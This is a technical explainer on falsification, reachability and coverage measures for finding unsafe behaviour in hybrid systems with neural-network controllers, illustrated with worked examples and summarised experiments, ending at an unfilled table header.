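# Exploring the state space of hybrid systems with neural networks to find unsafe behaviour

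## Hybrid systems, neural components and the search for unsafe behaviour

A hybrid system is one whose state changes continuously until some condition becomes true, then jumps or starts to follow different equations. In a car with an automatic gearbox, for example, speed and engine revolutions change smoothly within each gear, but the equations that relate them change at each shift. Heating controlled by a thermostat and aircraft with several flight modes are also hybrid systems.

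Engineers now build trained neural networks into hybrid systems, either to choose actions or to interpret sensor readings. A network learns from a finite number of samples, and the physical process around it can carry the system into states that those samples did not cover. Engineers therefore need to know whether the network and the process, running together, can reach a state that the designers consider unsafe. Most search for such states by simulation, and their methods differ mainly in how they choose the next simulation to run.

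### Modes, flows, guards and resets

*Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2018) gives the standard definition of a hybrid system, which has a finite set of modes and a finite number of continuous variables. Each mode has a flow, which is a differential equation for the variables, and an invariant, which is a condition that holds while the system stays in that mode. A guard is a condition on the variables that allows a transition from one mode to another. A reset assigns new values to some of the variables when the transition occurs. The full state consists of the current mode and the current values of the variables. The model is a hybrid automaton when drawn as a graph with modes as nodes and transitions as arrows.

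One example is a heated cabinet in a shed where the air stays at 10 °C. The cabinet has two variables, its temperature $T$ and a timer $c$ that counts the minutes since the burner last lit.

- In mode Off the cabinet cools: $\dot T = -0.1\,(T-10)$. The invariant is $T \ge 18$. The guard to On is $T \le 18$, and the reset sets $c$ to 0.
- In mode On the burner adds heat: $\dot T = -0.1\,(T-10) + 2$, with $\dot c = 1$. The burner must run for at least five minutes, so the guard to Off is $T \ge 22$ and $c \ge 5$. The invariant is $T \le 22$ or $c \le 5$.

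If the system starts in On at 18 °C with the timer at zero, the temperature passes 22 °C after about 4.1 minutes, but the timer still keeps the guard false. At five minutes the cabinet has reached 22.7 °C and the burner goes out. The cabinet then cools to 18 °C in about 4.6 minutes, the timer resets and the cycle repeats. The overshoot comes from the interaction of the timer with the heat equation, so an engineer who studied either alone would miss it.

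Resets can also change physical quantities. *Hybrid Automata and ε-Analysis on a Neural Oscillator* (2012) uses the example of a ball that bounces inelastically, so each impact reverses its direction and reduces its speed. Models of interest to engineers are often only slightly larger. The cruise control model in *Neural State Classification for Hybrid Systems* (2018), for example, has three continuous variables, six modes and eleven transitions.

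### Closing the loop with a neural network

Control engineers call the physical process the plant. In a closed loop, the controller reads the state of the plant and computes an action, the plant moves under that action, and the controller reads the new state. Schilling and Zimmermann (2024), in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, write one round of the loop in two lines, with $N$ for the network and $P$ for the plant:

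$$u_k = N(x_{k-1}), \qquad x_k = P(x_{k-1}, u_k).$$

Each action the network takes affects the next state it receives, so a slightly poor action early on can lead to inputs far from anything in the training data. Checking the network alone therefore does not establish that the loop is safe. Ivanov and colleagues treat verifying the network and verifying the loop as separate problems. Tools for verifying the network check whether its outputs stay within bounds when its inputs do, and most rely on linear constraints that cannot express the nonlinear dynamics of a typical plant.

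The equations above describe a neural controller, which receives a few numbers, such as distance and speed, and returns an action. A perception network instead receives a camera image and returns an estimate, such as an aircraft's distance from the runway centreline, which a conventional control law then acts on. To search for unsafe behaviour with a neural controller, the engineer varies the plant's starting state and the disturbances that act on it. With a perception network, the engineer also needs to produce an image for each state, and to vary the light, weather and road markings. The loop can then fail because the network's estimate from an image is wrong, even if the control law is sound.

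Many controllers use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, as their basic element. A ReLU neuron forms a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and outputs the result if it is positive and zero if it is not: $\max\{y, 0\}$. This one operation is enough to make a closed loop piecewise when the plant is perfectly smooth. Suppose a single neuron replaces the cabinet's thermostat and supplies heat at the rate $0.5\max\{22-T,\,0\}$. The plant has one linear equation and no modes of its own. The loop has two:

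$$\dot T = 12 - 0.6\,T \ \text{ for } T < 22, \qquad \dot T = 1 - 0.1\,T \ \text{ for } T \ge 22.$$

The two expressions agree at 22 °C, so the motion has no jump there, but the slope of the right-hand side changes from −0.6 to −0.1.

A larger network divides the state space in the same way. For any input, each neuron is either on or off, and *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (2022) calls the list of these on/off states the activation pattern. All the states that share a pattern form a region with flat sides, and inside it the network multiplies its input by a fixed matrix and adds a constant. *Safety verification of Neural-Network-based controllers* (Jouret, Saoud and Olaru, 2023) applies this to a linear plant $\dot x = Ax + Bu$. In region $j$ the closed loop follows $\dot x = (A + BE_j)x + BG_j$, where the network's weights determine $E_j$ and $G_j$, and the dynamics change when the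 state crosses into another region. If the plant is nonlinear, the dynamics inside each region are nonlinear too, but they still change abruptly at the boundaries.

*Neural Abstractions* (Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe, 2023) extends the idea to a complete hybrid automaton. The method trains ReLU networks to approximate nonlinear dynamics, then makes each activation pattern a mode, with the pattern's region as its invariant and a transition wherever the motion can cross a shared boundary. A network with $N$ hidden neurons has $2^N$ conceivable patterns, but most correspond to no state. A 12-neuron network for a steam governor produced 29 modes out of 4,096 conceivable patterns. By the rule of thumb in *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)*, the number of patterns that occur grows roughly as $N^n$, where $n$ is the number of inputs. This is far below $2^N$ for a large network with few inputs,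 but it rises steeply with each added input.

Networks with smooth activations have no such creases, but they can still be written as hybrid systems. The sigmoid, an S-shaped activation function, solves a quadratic differential equation, and Ivanov and colleagues use this property to rewrite a sigmoid network as a hybrid system with roughly one mode per layer.

### Trajectories, reachable sets and input signals

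A trajectory is the sequence of states that a system passes through from one starting state under one input signal. The input signal stands for whatever acts on the system from outside and may vary over time, such as a driver's throttle, a gust of wind or the movement of another vehicle. The reachable set collects the states on all the trajectories. Maler (2014), in *Algorithmic Verification of Continuous and Hybrid Systems*, defines it as a union over all starting states $x$ in a set $X_0$, all admissible input signals $\zeta$ and all times $s$ up to a horizon $t$:

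$$R_{[0,t]}(X_0) = \bigcup_{x \in X_0}\ \bigcup_{s \in [0,t]}\ \bigcup_{\zeta} R(x, \zeta, s).$$

The unsafe set contains the states that must never occur. For the cruise control above, these are all the states in which the car is travelling at least 1 m/s slower than the chosen speed. The system is unsafe if even one trajectory from an allowed starting state enters the unsafe set, and safe otherwise.

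The first version of the cabinet, with its thermostat and timer, shows how much the reachable temperatures depend on the inputs. If the shed stays at 10 °C and the cabinet starts at 18 °C, the reachable temperatures run from 18 to 22.7 °C. If the air in the shed can vary between 5 and 15 °C, the burner's compulsory five-minute run can heat the cabinet to 24.7 °C. When the unsafe set is everything above 24 °C, every test at a steady 10 °C will therefore pass, even though the cabinet can exceed 24 °C on a warm day.

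An input signal has a value at every instant, so the space of signals has infinitely many dimensions, and no search can work on it directly. The usual remedy is to describe each signal by a few control points and interpolate between them. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) does this for a standard benchmark, a simulated car with an automatic transmission. The car starts at rest and the simulation lasts 50 seconds. The throttle is set by seven evenly spaced points, each between 0 and 100, and the brake by three points, each between 0 and 325. A candidate test is a list of ten numbers, or a point in the box $[0,100]^7 \times [0,325]^3$.

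Ten dimensions are still too many for a grid, since trying ten values per control point would take ten billion simulations. The simplification also excludes some signals. Three brake points spaced evenly over 50 seconds, with the first and last at the two ends, are 25 seconds apart, so no candidate can represent a driver who brakes for only one second. Any violation found inside the box is a real violation of the model, because the interpolated signal is itself admissible, but a search that finds none leaves all faster-changing signals untested.

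### Turning a requirement into a number

"The car must not go too fast" is not precise enough for a computer to check. Signal temporal logic (STL), which Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic introduced in 2004, is a formal language for requirements on signals over time. Its smallest formulas have the form $h(x(t)) \ge 0$, where $h$ is some function of the state: "speed at most 120" becomes $120 - \text{speed}(t) \ge 0$. Logical and temporal operators build longer formulas from these. Every formula also has a robustness, written $\rho$, which is the margin by which a trajectory meets it. A positive value means that the trajectory satisfies the formula and a negative value means that it does not. The rules for computing it, with $\rho(\varphi, t)$ for the robustness of the formula $\varphi$ at time $t$, are:

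| Formula | Reading | Robustness at time $t$ |
|---|---|---|
| $h(x) \ge 0$ | the basic condition holds now | $h(x(t))$ |
| $\neg\varphi$ | not $\varphi$ | $-\rho(\varphi,t)$ |
| $\varphi_1 \wedge \varphi_2$ | both hold | $\min(\rho(\varphi_1,t),\ \rho(\varphi_2,t))$ |
| $\varphi_1 \vee \varphi_2$ | at least one holds | $\max(\rho(\varphi_1,t),\ \rho(\varphi_2,t))$ |
| $\mathbf{G}_{[a,b]}\varphi$ | $\varphi$ holds throughout the window from $a$ to $b$ | $\inf_{t' \in t+[a,b]} \rho(\varphi,t')$ |
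| $\mathbf{F}_{[a,b]}\varphi$ | $\varphi$ holds at some time in the window | $\sup_{t' \in t+[a,b]} \rho(\varphi,t')$ |
| $\varphi_1 \mathbf{U}_{[a,b]} \varphi_2$ | $\varphi_1$ holds until $\varphi_2$ does, within the window | $\sup_{t' \in t+[a,b]} \min\big(\rho(\varphi_2,t'),\ \inf_{t'' \in [t,t']} \rho(\varphi_1,t'')\big)$ |

Here inf and sup are the lowest and highest values over a time interval, or the limits that the values approach. A conjunction has the robustness of its less robust part, and an "always" formula has the lowest robustness that the condition inside it takes at any time in the interval.

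One requirement for the automatic transmission is that the speed stay at or below 120 for the first 20 seconds, written $\mathbf{G}_{[0,20]}(\text{speed} \le 120)$. By the rules above, its robustness is 120 minus the highest speed in that window. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues compare two inputs, both with no braking. In the first, the driver holds full throttle at the first three control points and none afterwards. The speed peaks at 119.6 within the window, so the robustness is about +0.4. The car passes 120 shortly after 20 seconds, when the requirement no longer applies. In the second, the driver holds full throttle to the end. The speed reaches 120.2 at 20 seconds, so the robustness is about −0.2 and the trajectory is a counterexample.

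A pass-or-fail check would separate these two runs but would give the near miss the same result as a run in which the car never moved. Fainekos and Pappas (2009) addressed this loss of information in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, using metric temporal logic, a close relative of STL. They proved that if a signal satisfies a requirement with robustness $\varepsilon$, then every signal inside a tube of radius $\varepsilon$ around it, meaning within $\varepsilon$ of it at all times, also satisfies the requirement. The tube around the near miss above has a radius of 0.4. Robustness is therefore a distance in the units of the signal as well as a score for a search.

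### Falsification as minimisation

Falsification is the search for a starting state and an input signal that make the system break its requirement. Robustness turns it into a numerical problem:

$$\min_{x_0,\,u}\ \rho\big(\varphi,\ \mathcal{M}(x_0,u),\ 0\big),$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is the simulator, $x_0$ the starting state and $u$ the input signal. The search need not find the true minimum, because any value below zero is a counterexample. Random sampling would work in principle. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, point out that it becomes inefficient or hopeless when failures are rare, and a score that falls as danger approaches gives the search something to follow.

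The score is hard for a search to follow, however, because it is non-smooth, with min and max switching abruptly from one argument to another. In an aviation example from the survey by Corso and colleagues, two aircraft must never be within 500 feet of each other horizontally and within 100 feet vertically at the same moment. The robustness at each instant is the larger of two margins, horizontal distance minus 500 and vertical distance minus 100. If the aircraft are 2,000 feet apart horizontally and 50 feet apart vertically, the robustness is 1,500, and a small change in altitude does not affect it. Altitude matters only once the horizontal margin falls below the vertical one. The example also shows a problem of scale, as quantities with large values tend to mask those with small ones.

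The speed requirement also has inputs that do not affect its score. Suppose straight lines join the transmission's control points, and the first and last points sit at 0 and 50 seconds. The last three throttle points and the last brake point then affect only what happens after the 20-second window, so varying these four of the ten numbers gives an optimiser no useful information.

The robustness score is also non-convex, meaning that its value halfway between two inputs can be higher than the average of its values at those inputs. A search that only moves downhill can therefore get stuck in a local minimum that isn't the lowest point. For example, an intruding aircraft might cause a near collision by turning left or by turning right, but pass at a safe distance on the course halfway between. The search is harder still because every gear shift, guard and ReLU crease in the simulator can change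 how the trajectory responds to the input. Goyal, Dewaskar and Duggirala (2022) observe in *NExG* that two neighbouring states can follow different sequences of mode changes and end up far apart. For these reasons, most falsification tools use search methods that need no derivatives, several of which are compared in the case of the levitating magnet.

### Why nobody can simply compute the answer

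No algorithm can correctly decide, for every hybrid system, whether the system can reach its unsafe set. Such an algorithm would make searching for unsafe behaviour unnecessary. Alur, Courcoubetis and colleagues introduced the hybrid automaton formalism in *Hybrid Automata*, where they already noted that the problem is undecidable even for very restricted classes of system. Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1998) showed in *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* that the problem is decidable for clocks that all run at the same rate, but that adding one stopwatch, a clock that can pause, is enough to make it undecidable.

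A neural controller causes the same difficulty even when the plant is trivial. Schilling and Zimmermann prove this with a plant that only passes the network's output back as the next state. They start from a two-counter machine, a toy computer with a numbered list of instructions that add one to a counter, subtract one, or jump to another line if a counter is zero. No program can decide, for every such machine, whether it eventually stops. They then construct a ReLU network with six hidden layers that carries out exactly one step of the machine. Its three inputs are the current line number and the two counters, and its three outputs are their values after the step. The closed loop repeats this step for ever, so deciding whether it can reach a state on the STOP line means deciding whether the machine stops.

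This argument depends on the loop. Reachability for a single pass through a ReLU network is NP-complete, so it is solvable but can take a lot of computation in the worst case. The proof also needs an unlimited number of rounds, while real requirements usually have a time limit. A time limit helps if the plant is simple enough, because a ReLU network maps a flat-sided region to a finite collection of flat-sided regions, which a computer can track step by step. But *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) treats even the bounded-time problem as undecidable when the plant is nonlinear, as in aircraft collision avoidance.

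Verification tools compute a set that contains every reachable state and probably some unreachable ones. If this set does not overlap the unsafe set, this proves that the model is safe. If the two sets overlap, the result is inconclusive, because the system may be unable to reach any of the states in the overlap. Model size is another obstacle. Abate and colleagues reported that the largest nonlinear model in the annual competition for these tools had seven variables.

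### Falsification, exploration and verification

A counterexample is more conclusive than most test results because anyone with the same simulator can rerun its starting state and input signal and watch the requirement fail. It shows only that the model fails, so an engineer still has to ask whether the physical system would do the same. It also does not show how often the failure would occur in service. Corso and colleagues treat finding the most likely failure and estimating the overall probability of failure as separate tasks, each of which needs a model of how likely the disturbances are.

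A search that finds no unsafe behaviour does not prove that the system is safe. The system may be safe, but the optimiser may also have got stuck in a local minimum, the control points may have been too coarse, or the simulation budget may have run out, and the output looks the same in every case. More runs raise confidence, but a finite number cannot test every trajectory of a system with a continuum of states. A single run can sometimes prove safety for a whole neighbourhood of initial states, however. If an engineer can show that all trajectories starting near a simulated one stay within a distance $\delta$ of it, and the simulated trajectory's robustness is greater than $\delta$, then by a result of Fainekos and Pappas all of them are safe. The bound $\delta$ is easiest to obtain where the dynamics are simple, and mode switches and neural controllers tend to make it unavailable.

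Falsification stops at the first violation, which suits an engineer who wants to know whether a fixed requirement can fail. Goyal and colleagues argue that it serves designers poorly at earlier stages. The optimiser uses a score to choose trajectories, so they are scattered and give little intuition about how neighbouring behaviours are related. If the requirement changes during testing, the earlier runs may be of no further use. Designers may also want to see trajectories that come close to the unsafe set without entering it, but falsification tools are designed to return a single violation.

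State-space exploration aims instead to visit the reachable states systematically. A designer can ask for a trajectory that passes near a chosen state at a chosen time, fill in untested regions, or follow the edge of safe operation. The trajectories remain useful when the requirement changes, because the search did not depend on it. Exploration proves nothing about the states between its trajectories, so it is no closer to verification than falsification is. Falsification can stop once it finds a violation, but a designer exploring the state space needs a measure of coverage to tell how much is left.

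## Measuring how much of the space has been explored

A coverage measure takes a set of tests and a space, and returns a number for how thoroughly the tests cover that space. During a search, the number helps an engineer decide where to test next. If the search finds no failure, the number helps the engineer judge how far to trust that result. The number depends on the space the engineer chooses, because the same hundred simulations can cover one space thoroughly and very little of another.

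### Choosing a space

| Space | What full coverage would mean | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Input signals | The tests have tried every region of the input box | Very different inputs can produce the same behaviour |
| Visited states | Trajectories have passed through every region of the state space | Nobody knows in advance which regions are reachable |
| Outputs | The observed signals have taken every range of values | Different internal states can give the same output |
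| Discrete modes | The runs have entered every mode and taken every transition | The score ignores the continuous state inside each mode |
| Failures | The failures found include every kind that exists | The full set of failures is unknown |

Inputs are the easiest to work with because, once control points describe a signal, the input space is a box of known size and the engineer can place a test anywhere in it. Adimoolam, Dang and colleagues (2017), in *Classification and Coverage-Based Falsification for Embedded Control Systems*, chose inputs over states because the internal state of a large industrial model is often hard to obtain. Some regions of the state space may also be impossible to reach, so a search that aims for state coverage can spend much of its time trying to reach them. However, states are more directly relevant to safety, since the unsafe set is a set of states.

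Testers sometimes write an output coverage goal as a requirement to falsify, so that a test suite that breaks the requirement has produced a particular behaviour they wanted to see. *On Input Generators for Cyber-Physical Systems Falsification* (Ramezani, Donzé and colleagues, 2024) describes an industrial benchmark in which testers wrote some of their coverage goals this way.

There are finitely many modes, so covering them all is conceivable. A test suite for the earlier cruise control model could enter all six modes and take all eleven transitions, yet visit each mode at only one speed.

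If the system has a neural component, engineers can also count the neurons that the tests activate, as described in the case of cruise and fuel control. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) cites earlier evidence that tests that activate more neurons are not necessarily better at detecting faults. It proposes measuring coverage over a symbolic model of the world instead, by counting the objects, relations, hazardous interactions and known failure modes that the tests exercise.

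### Four ways to score a set of tests

Suppose the space is the interval from 0 to 1 and there are two sets of five tests. The spread set is 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The bunched set is 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.10.

Grid-cell coverage divides the space into cells and reports the share that contain at least one test. With five cells of width 0.2, the spread set scores 100% and the bunched set 20%. With a hundred cells of width 0.01, both sets score 5%, because each test falls in its own cell and the score doesn't depend on where the occupied cells are. Ramezani and colleagues accept this dependence on cell size because the resulting number is easy to interpret. They note that going from 10 to 20 cells per dimension can cut the score of the same set of signals by half or more.

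Dispersion is the radius of the largest ball in the space that contains no test. For a set of tests $V$ in a space $X$ with distance $d$, it is

$$\max_{x \in X}\ \min_{v \in V}\ d(x, v).$$

The spread set has a dispersion of 0.1, since no point of the interval is more than 0.1 from the nearest test. The bunched set has a dispersion of 0.9, because the point 1 is 0.9 from the nearest test. Dispersion depends only on the point farthest from its nearest test. Corso and colleagues describe it as potentially too conservative and hard to compute in many dimensions.

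Average dispersion on a grid avoids both problems. The engineer lays down $n$ grid points with spacing $\delta$, finds the distance $d_j$ from each grid point to its nearest test, and computes

$$C_{\text{disp}} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{\min(d_j, \delta)}{\delta}.$$

If the grid points are at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, each is 0.1 from a test in the spread set, so that set scores 0.5. The bunched set scores 0.23. A score of 1 requires a test on every grid point, so a finer grid makes the measure stricter. It also takes more computation.

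Star discrepancy measures how evenly the tests lie. After scaling the space to a unit cube, consider every box $[0,b]$ with one corner at the origin, and compare the share of tests inside the box with the box's volume:

$$D^*(V) = \sup_{b}\ \left|\ \frac{|V \cap [0,b]|}{|V|} - \mathrm{vol}([0,b])\ \right|.$$

For the spread set, the box from 0 to 0.1 holds one fifth of the tests in one tenth of the length, a difference of 0.1. No other box starting at 0 has a larger difference, so the star discrepancy is 0.1. For the bunched set, the same box holds all the tests, so the star discrepancy is 0.9. Coverage is $1 - D^*$, which is 0.9 for the spread set and 0.1 for the bunched set. Corso and colleagues instead take the maximum over all subregions of the space. If boxes may start anywhere, the spread set's discrepancy is 0.2.

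Dispersion and star discrepancy agree on these two sets, but one can change without the other. If an engineer adds the other set to the spread set, making ten tests, the dispersion stays at 0.1. The star discrepancy rises from 0.1 to 0.5, because six of the ten tests now lie in the first tenth of the interval. The coverage score therefore falls from 0.9 to 0.5, although the engineer has only added tests. Adimoolam and colleagues used a version of grid-cell coverage because they wanted a measure that could never fall when tests are added.

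Star discrepancy is more useful for comparing ways of placing points. For 100 points, Dang (2018) gives a discrepancy of 0.048 for a Faure sequence and 0.05 for a Halton sequence, both of which follow fixed rules designed to space points evenly. Points from a standard pseudo-random generator have a discrepancy of 0.1. In the coverage form, these values become about 0.95 for the two sequences and 0.9 for the pseudo-random points, so even unguided random sampling can produce a value that looks high.

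### When coverage proves safety

Coverage can support a proof if the engineer also knows how fast neighbouring trajectories separate. Suppose the tests leave no allowed starting state farther than $r$ from a tested one, so that their dispersion in the starting set is at most $r$. Suppose also that trajectories spread by at most a factor $L$ up to the time horizon. With $\xi_a(t)$ for the state at time $t$ after starting from $a$, this means that for any two starting states $a$ and $b$

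$$\|\xi_a(t) - \xi_b(t)\| \le L\,\|a-b\|.$$

Let $m$ be the smallest margin by which any tested trajectory meets the requirement. Every untested starting state $y$ lies within $r$ of some tested state $x$, so the trajectory from $y$ stays within $L r$ of the trajectory from $x$. If $m > L r$, then by the result of Fainekos and Pappas the trajectory from every such $y$ also meets the requirement, so the whole starting set is safe.

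With $r = 0.1$, $L = 3$ and $m = 0.4$, every untested trajectory stays within 0.3 of a tested one, which is 0.1 less than the margin. With $L = 5$ the distance could reach 0.5, and the same tests would not prove the system safe. The tests need not be evenly spaced. A test with margin $m_i$ shows that all starting states closer to it than $m_i/L$ are safe, so an engineer can place tests sparsely where margins are large and densely where they are small.

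$L$ is the difficult part because it must hold for every pair of starting states, including those not simulated. For smooth dynamics, if the distance between trajectories grows at a relative rate of at most $\lambda$, then $L = e^{\lambda T}$ over a horizon $T$. With $\lambda = 1$ per second and $T = 5$ seconds, $L \approx 148$, so a margin of 0.4 requires a dispersion below 0.0027.

A mode switch can remove the bound. For example, a cart placed on a shelf before its edge at position 0.95 stays still, while a cart placed at the edge or beyond it rolls away at speed 1. The allowed starting positions run from 0 to 1, and positions of 1.5 or more are unsafe. The cart stays still in all five tests of the spread set. Their smallest margin is 0.6, and the distances between them never grow, which suggests $L = 1$. Since 0.6 is greater than 0.1, the covering argument would then wrongly imply that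 the whole starting set is safe, even though a cart that starts at 0.96 reaches 1.5 after 0.54 seconds.

The mistake was to estimate $L$ from the tests. Carts that start at 0.949 and 0.951 are 0.002 apart, and one second later they are 1.002 apart, so $L$ would have to be at least 501. Starting positions closer to the edge, on opposite sides of it, give arbitrarily large ratios, so no finite $L$ exists. The argument holds separately for the carts on each side, but to use it that way an engineer has to know where the boundary between mode sequences lies and put tests on both sides. The creases of a ReLU controller are less harmful because the network's output is continuous across them. With a smooth plant, $L$ therefore remains finite over a bounded region and time, though it may be very large.

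In a related result, Adimoolam and colleagues prove that a search that keeps entering new grid cells will eventually find a counterexample if the cells are small enough. They assume that the system's output depends continuously on its input parameters, and that a robust counterexample exists, meaning one surrounded by a neighbourhood of other violations. By continuity, some region of the input box then contains only violating inputs. Once the cells are small enough, at least one fits inside this region, and the search must eventually test it. The theorem gives no way to calculate how small the cells must be, because this depends on a counterexample that nobody has found yet. Mode switches can also destroy the continuity that the theorem assumes.

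### Many dimensions and an unknown total

Dividing each axis into ten gives 100 cells in two dimensions and a million in six. At one second per simulation, testing each of the million cells once takes eleven and a half days. Adimoolam and colleagues also studied an automotive fuel cell model that needs one to two minutes per simulation, so a million tests would take two to four years.

The number of tests needed for the covering argument grows in the same way. If distance is the largest difference in any coordinate, then achieving a dispersion of 0.1 in a unit cube takes five tests per axis, or 15,625 tests in six dimensions. If $L$ is 30 instead of 3 and the margin is still 0.4, the engineer needs 38 tests per axis, or about three billion in total.

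One response is to measure coverage on a logarithmic scale. Adimoolam and colleagues divide the logarithm of the number of occupied cells by the logarithm of the total number. One of their test problems has ten control points, each with a range of 40, and dividing each range into intervals of 4 gives ten billion cells. A thousand simulations, each in a different cell, would occupy one ten-millionth of the cells but score 0.3. The logarithm keeps the score in a convenient range, and new tests still never lower it, but a score of 0.3 does not mean that 30% of the cells are occupied.

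Another response is to measure coverage in a few dimensions at a time. Ramezani and colleagues drew 500 points in a three-dimensional box from a bell-shaped distribution centred away from the middle of the box. The points occupied 41.2% of the 1,000 three-dimensional cells, but 88% of the 100 cells in a projection onto two dimensions. The higher figure does not measure coverage of combinations of three values. The case of camera-guided braking and taxiing uses a systematic form of this idea, called k-wise coverage.

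Another problem with state coverage is that the denominator, the number of reachable cells, is unknown. The heated cabinet from the previous section, in a shed at a steady 10 °C, can only reach temperatures from 18 to 22.7 °C. If an engineer measures coverage over 0 to 50 °C in one-degree cells, the tests can reach at most five of the fifty cells. A search that had visited every reachable temperature would score 10%, and a stopping rule such as "stop at 90%" would never be met.

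Corso and colleagues describe a remedy that Esposito, Kim and Kumar proposed in 2004. The engineer tracks growth, which is the increase in coverage per added test, and stops when growth falls below a threshold. The engineer then doesn't need to know the total, but growth also falls when new tests repeat earlier ones. If the shed's air can vary between 5 and 15 °C and every test holds it at 10 °C, growth falls to zero after the tests have filled five cells, while the cells for 23 and 24 °C remain empty.

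### Coverage as a guide for falsification

Coverage and falsification pull a search in different directions. Most of a well-designed system's input space leads to correct behaviour, so filling it evenly uses up simulations far from any failure. Minimising robustness concentrates the simulations near the lowest score so far, where the search can get stuck. Adimoolam and colleagues tried to combine the two in an algorithm with these steps:

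1. Simulate a batch of inputs drawn uniformly from the input box and compute their robustness.
2. Cut any rectangle that holds enough tests into two with a flat cut at right angles to one axis. The algorithm chooses the cut that best separates tests of below-average robustness from those above, with larger penalties for tests that lie far on the wrong side.
3. Choose which rectangles to sample next. In the experiments, half the weight went to rectangles with low robustness and half to rectangles with low coverage. Each new test goes into a cell that no earlier test has occupied.
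4. Add extra tests in any rectangle with an unusually low score, since averages could hide it.
5. After a set time, start a local search from the lowest-scoring points. The local search is CMA-ES, which draws samples from a bell-shaped distribution and repeatedly moves and reshapes it towards the better ones.

They compared the combined algorithm with existing methods on three car models, using several random seeds because the results depend on chance. The powertrain model controls the ratio of air to fuel in an engine, and its input was a pedal angle with ten control points. On this model, the combined algorithm found a violation with all four seeds, in 2,101 to 2,891 seconds. CMA-ES alone found none within 5,000 seconds with any seed. Random sampling that entered only new cells succeeded with two of the four seeds. S-TaLiRo, an established falsification tool, found a violation in 4,481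 seconds.

The second model was an automatic transmission with ten control points for throttle and brake. The combined algorithm again succeeded with all four seeds, taking 996 to 1,720 seconds, while CMA-ES succeeded with two of the four. In both experiments, the researchers had narrowed the input ranges to make violations harder to find.

The fuel cell model gave a less favourable result. With coarse cells, the algorithm and plain uniform random sampling each succeeded with three of four seeds. With cells one fifth as wide along each axis, the algorithm succeeded with only one. The researchers explain that smaller cells let the search spend more time near places it had already explored, since a point just beside an old test now counted as new. Each run was limited to 2,700 seconds, enough for about 22 to 45 simulations if they ran one after another, so four seeds are weak evidence for ranking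 the methods. The experiment does show that cell size can change the outcome of a search as well as its score.

### Signals that cover well and signals that cause failures

Ramezani and colleagues asked whether inputs that cover the space better also reveal more failures. They compared ways of generating input signals from a few parameters. A pulse generator switches between a low and a high value, with parameters such as the period and pulse width. A sinusoidal generator produces waves that can grow or decay. Piecewise generators join control points with steps, straight lines or smooth curves.

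They measured coverage in two ways. For space-time coverage, they treated time as an extra dimension, divided the combined space into cells, and counted the cells that at least one signal passes through. For frequency coverage, they used a Fourier transform to find each signal's frequencies and counted the frequency cells in which some signal has a significant component. Both scores take little computation, but a single signal can inflate the first. In one of their illustrations, a rapidly oscillating signal passes through every cell of the time-value grid and so achieves 100% coverage. A constant signal, such as a driver holding the pedal steady at any chosen level, stays within those cells but has not been tested.

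The sinusoidal generator had the best coverage on both measures in samples of up to 1,000 random signals. Piecewise signals did well in space and time but never covered more than 10% of the frequency cells, and pulses were average on both measures. The researchers then ran each generator with four search methods on 44 requirements from standard benchmarks, with five attempts per requirement and at most 1,000 simulations per attempt.

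| Generator | Parameters per input | Requirements broken, best search method | Successful attempts out of 220, same method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulse | 1 | 33 | 165 |
| Sinusoidal | 1 | 31 | 140 |
| Pulse | 5 | 44 | 209 |
| Sinusoidal | 5 | 40 | 196 |
| Piecewise, steps | 5 | 43 | 213 |

Pulses therefore did better than sinusoids despite covering less of the space. The contrast is sharpest with one parameter, where the pulse generator could use only the minimum and maximum values at a fixed period and had low coverage on both measures. Ramezani and colleagues suggest that sinusoids are too regular, while the signals that violate requirements tend to contain jumps and switches between extremes. They also note that failures cluster, so an even spread of tests can miss them. They conclude that low coverage is a reason to continue testing, but high coverage is not a sufficient reason to stop,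 because a counterexample may still exist.

Each generator in these results produces only its own limited family of signals. The results show that an engineer cannot use a coverage score to tell whether the chosen family contains the signals that matter, but they do not rule out that coverage is useful within a family.

### Whether the failures found represent all kinds of failure

After a search has found some failures, an engineer may want to know whether other kinds remain. For example, a drone that drifts off course to the left in every failure found might also drift right under different gusts. The relevant space is then the set of disturbances that cause failure. The steam condenser example covers the separate question of how large that set is.

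Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer (2023), in *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference*, applied average dispersion to the failures alone. One of their systems was an inverted pendulum that a small neural network balances while random torques disturb it. Their sampler used derivatives of the simulator and the network to move towards failures. With 10,000 samples, its failures scored 0.75, compared with 0.024 for ordinary random (Monte Carlo) sampling. In a driving scenario with a pedestrian, the same sampler scored only 0.020. That score is hard to interpret because the grid also covers disturbances that cause no failure, and the highest score possible for failures is unknown.

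A follow-up study, *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, 2024), replaced the grid with a sample of true failures. It started from a probability model that assigns a likelihood to every possible sequence of disturbances, such as sensor noise. The failure distribution is this model restricted to the sequences that cause failure, with their relative likelihoods unchanged. The study ran Monte Carlo simulations until it had 1,000 true failures for each test problem. It then defined a neighbourhood around each one, extending to the fifth-nearest other failure in the sample. Coverage is the share of these neighbourhoods that contain at least one failure from the method under test. A second score, density, is high when the method's samples fall where true failures are common.

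Their own method uses a diffusion model, a neural network that turns random noise into realistic samples in a series of small steps. The network first learns to produce ordinary disturbances. In each later round, it generates disturbances for requested robustness values ranging from the current threshold down to failure, and the simulator computes the actual robustness under each disturbance. The algorithm then lowers the threshold so that a fixed fraction of the new samples, between 30% and 50%, falls below it, and retrains the network on low-robustness samples from all rounds. The threshold eventually reaches the failure level.

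The researchers compared this with adaptive stress testing, which trains a reinforcement learning agent to cause likely failures. Their five test problems included a simulated lunar lander with 400 disturbance values per run and an F-16 ground collision avoidance system with 1,200.

| Problem and method | Share of samples that fail | Density | Coverage of true failures |
|---|---|---|---|
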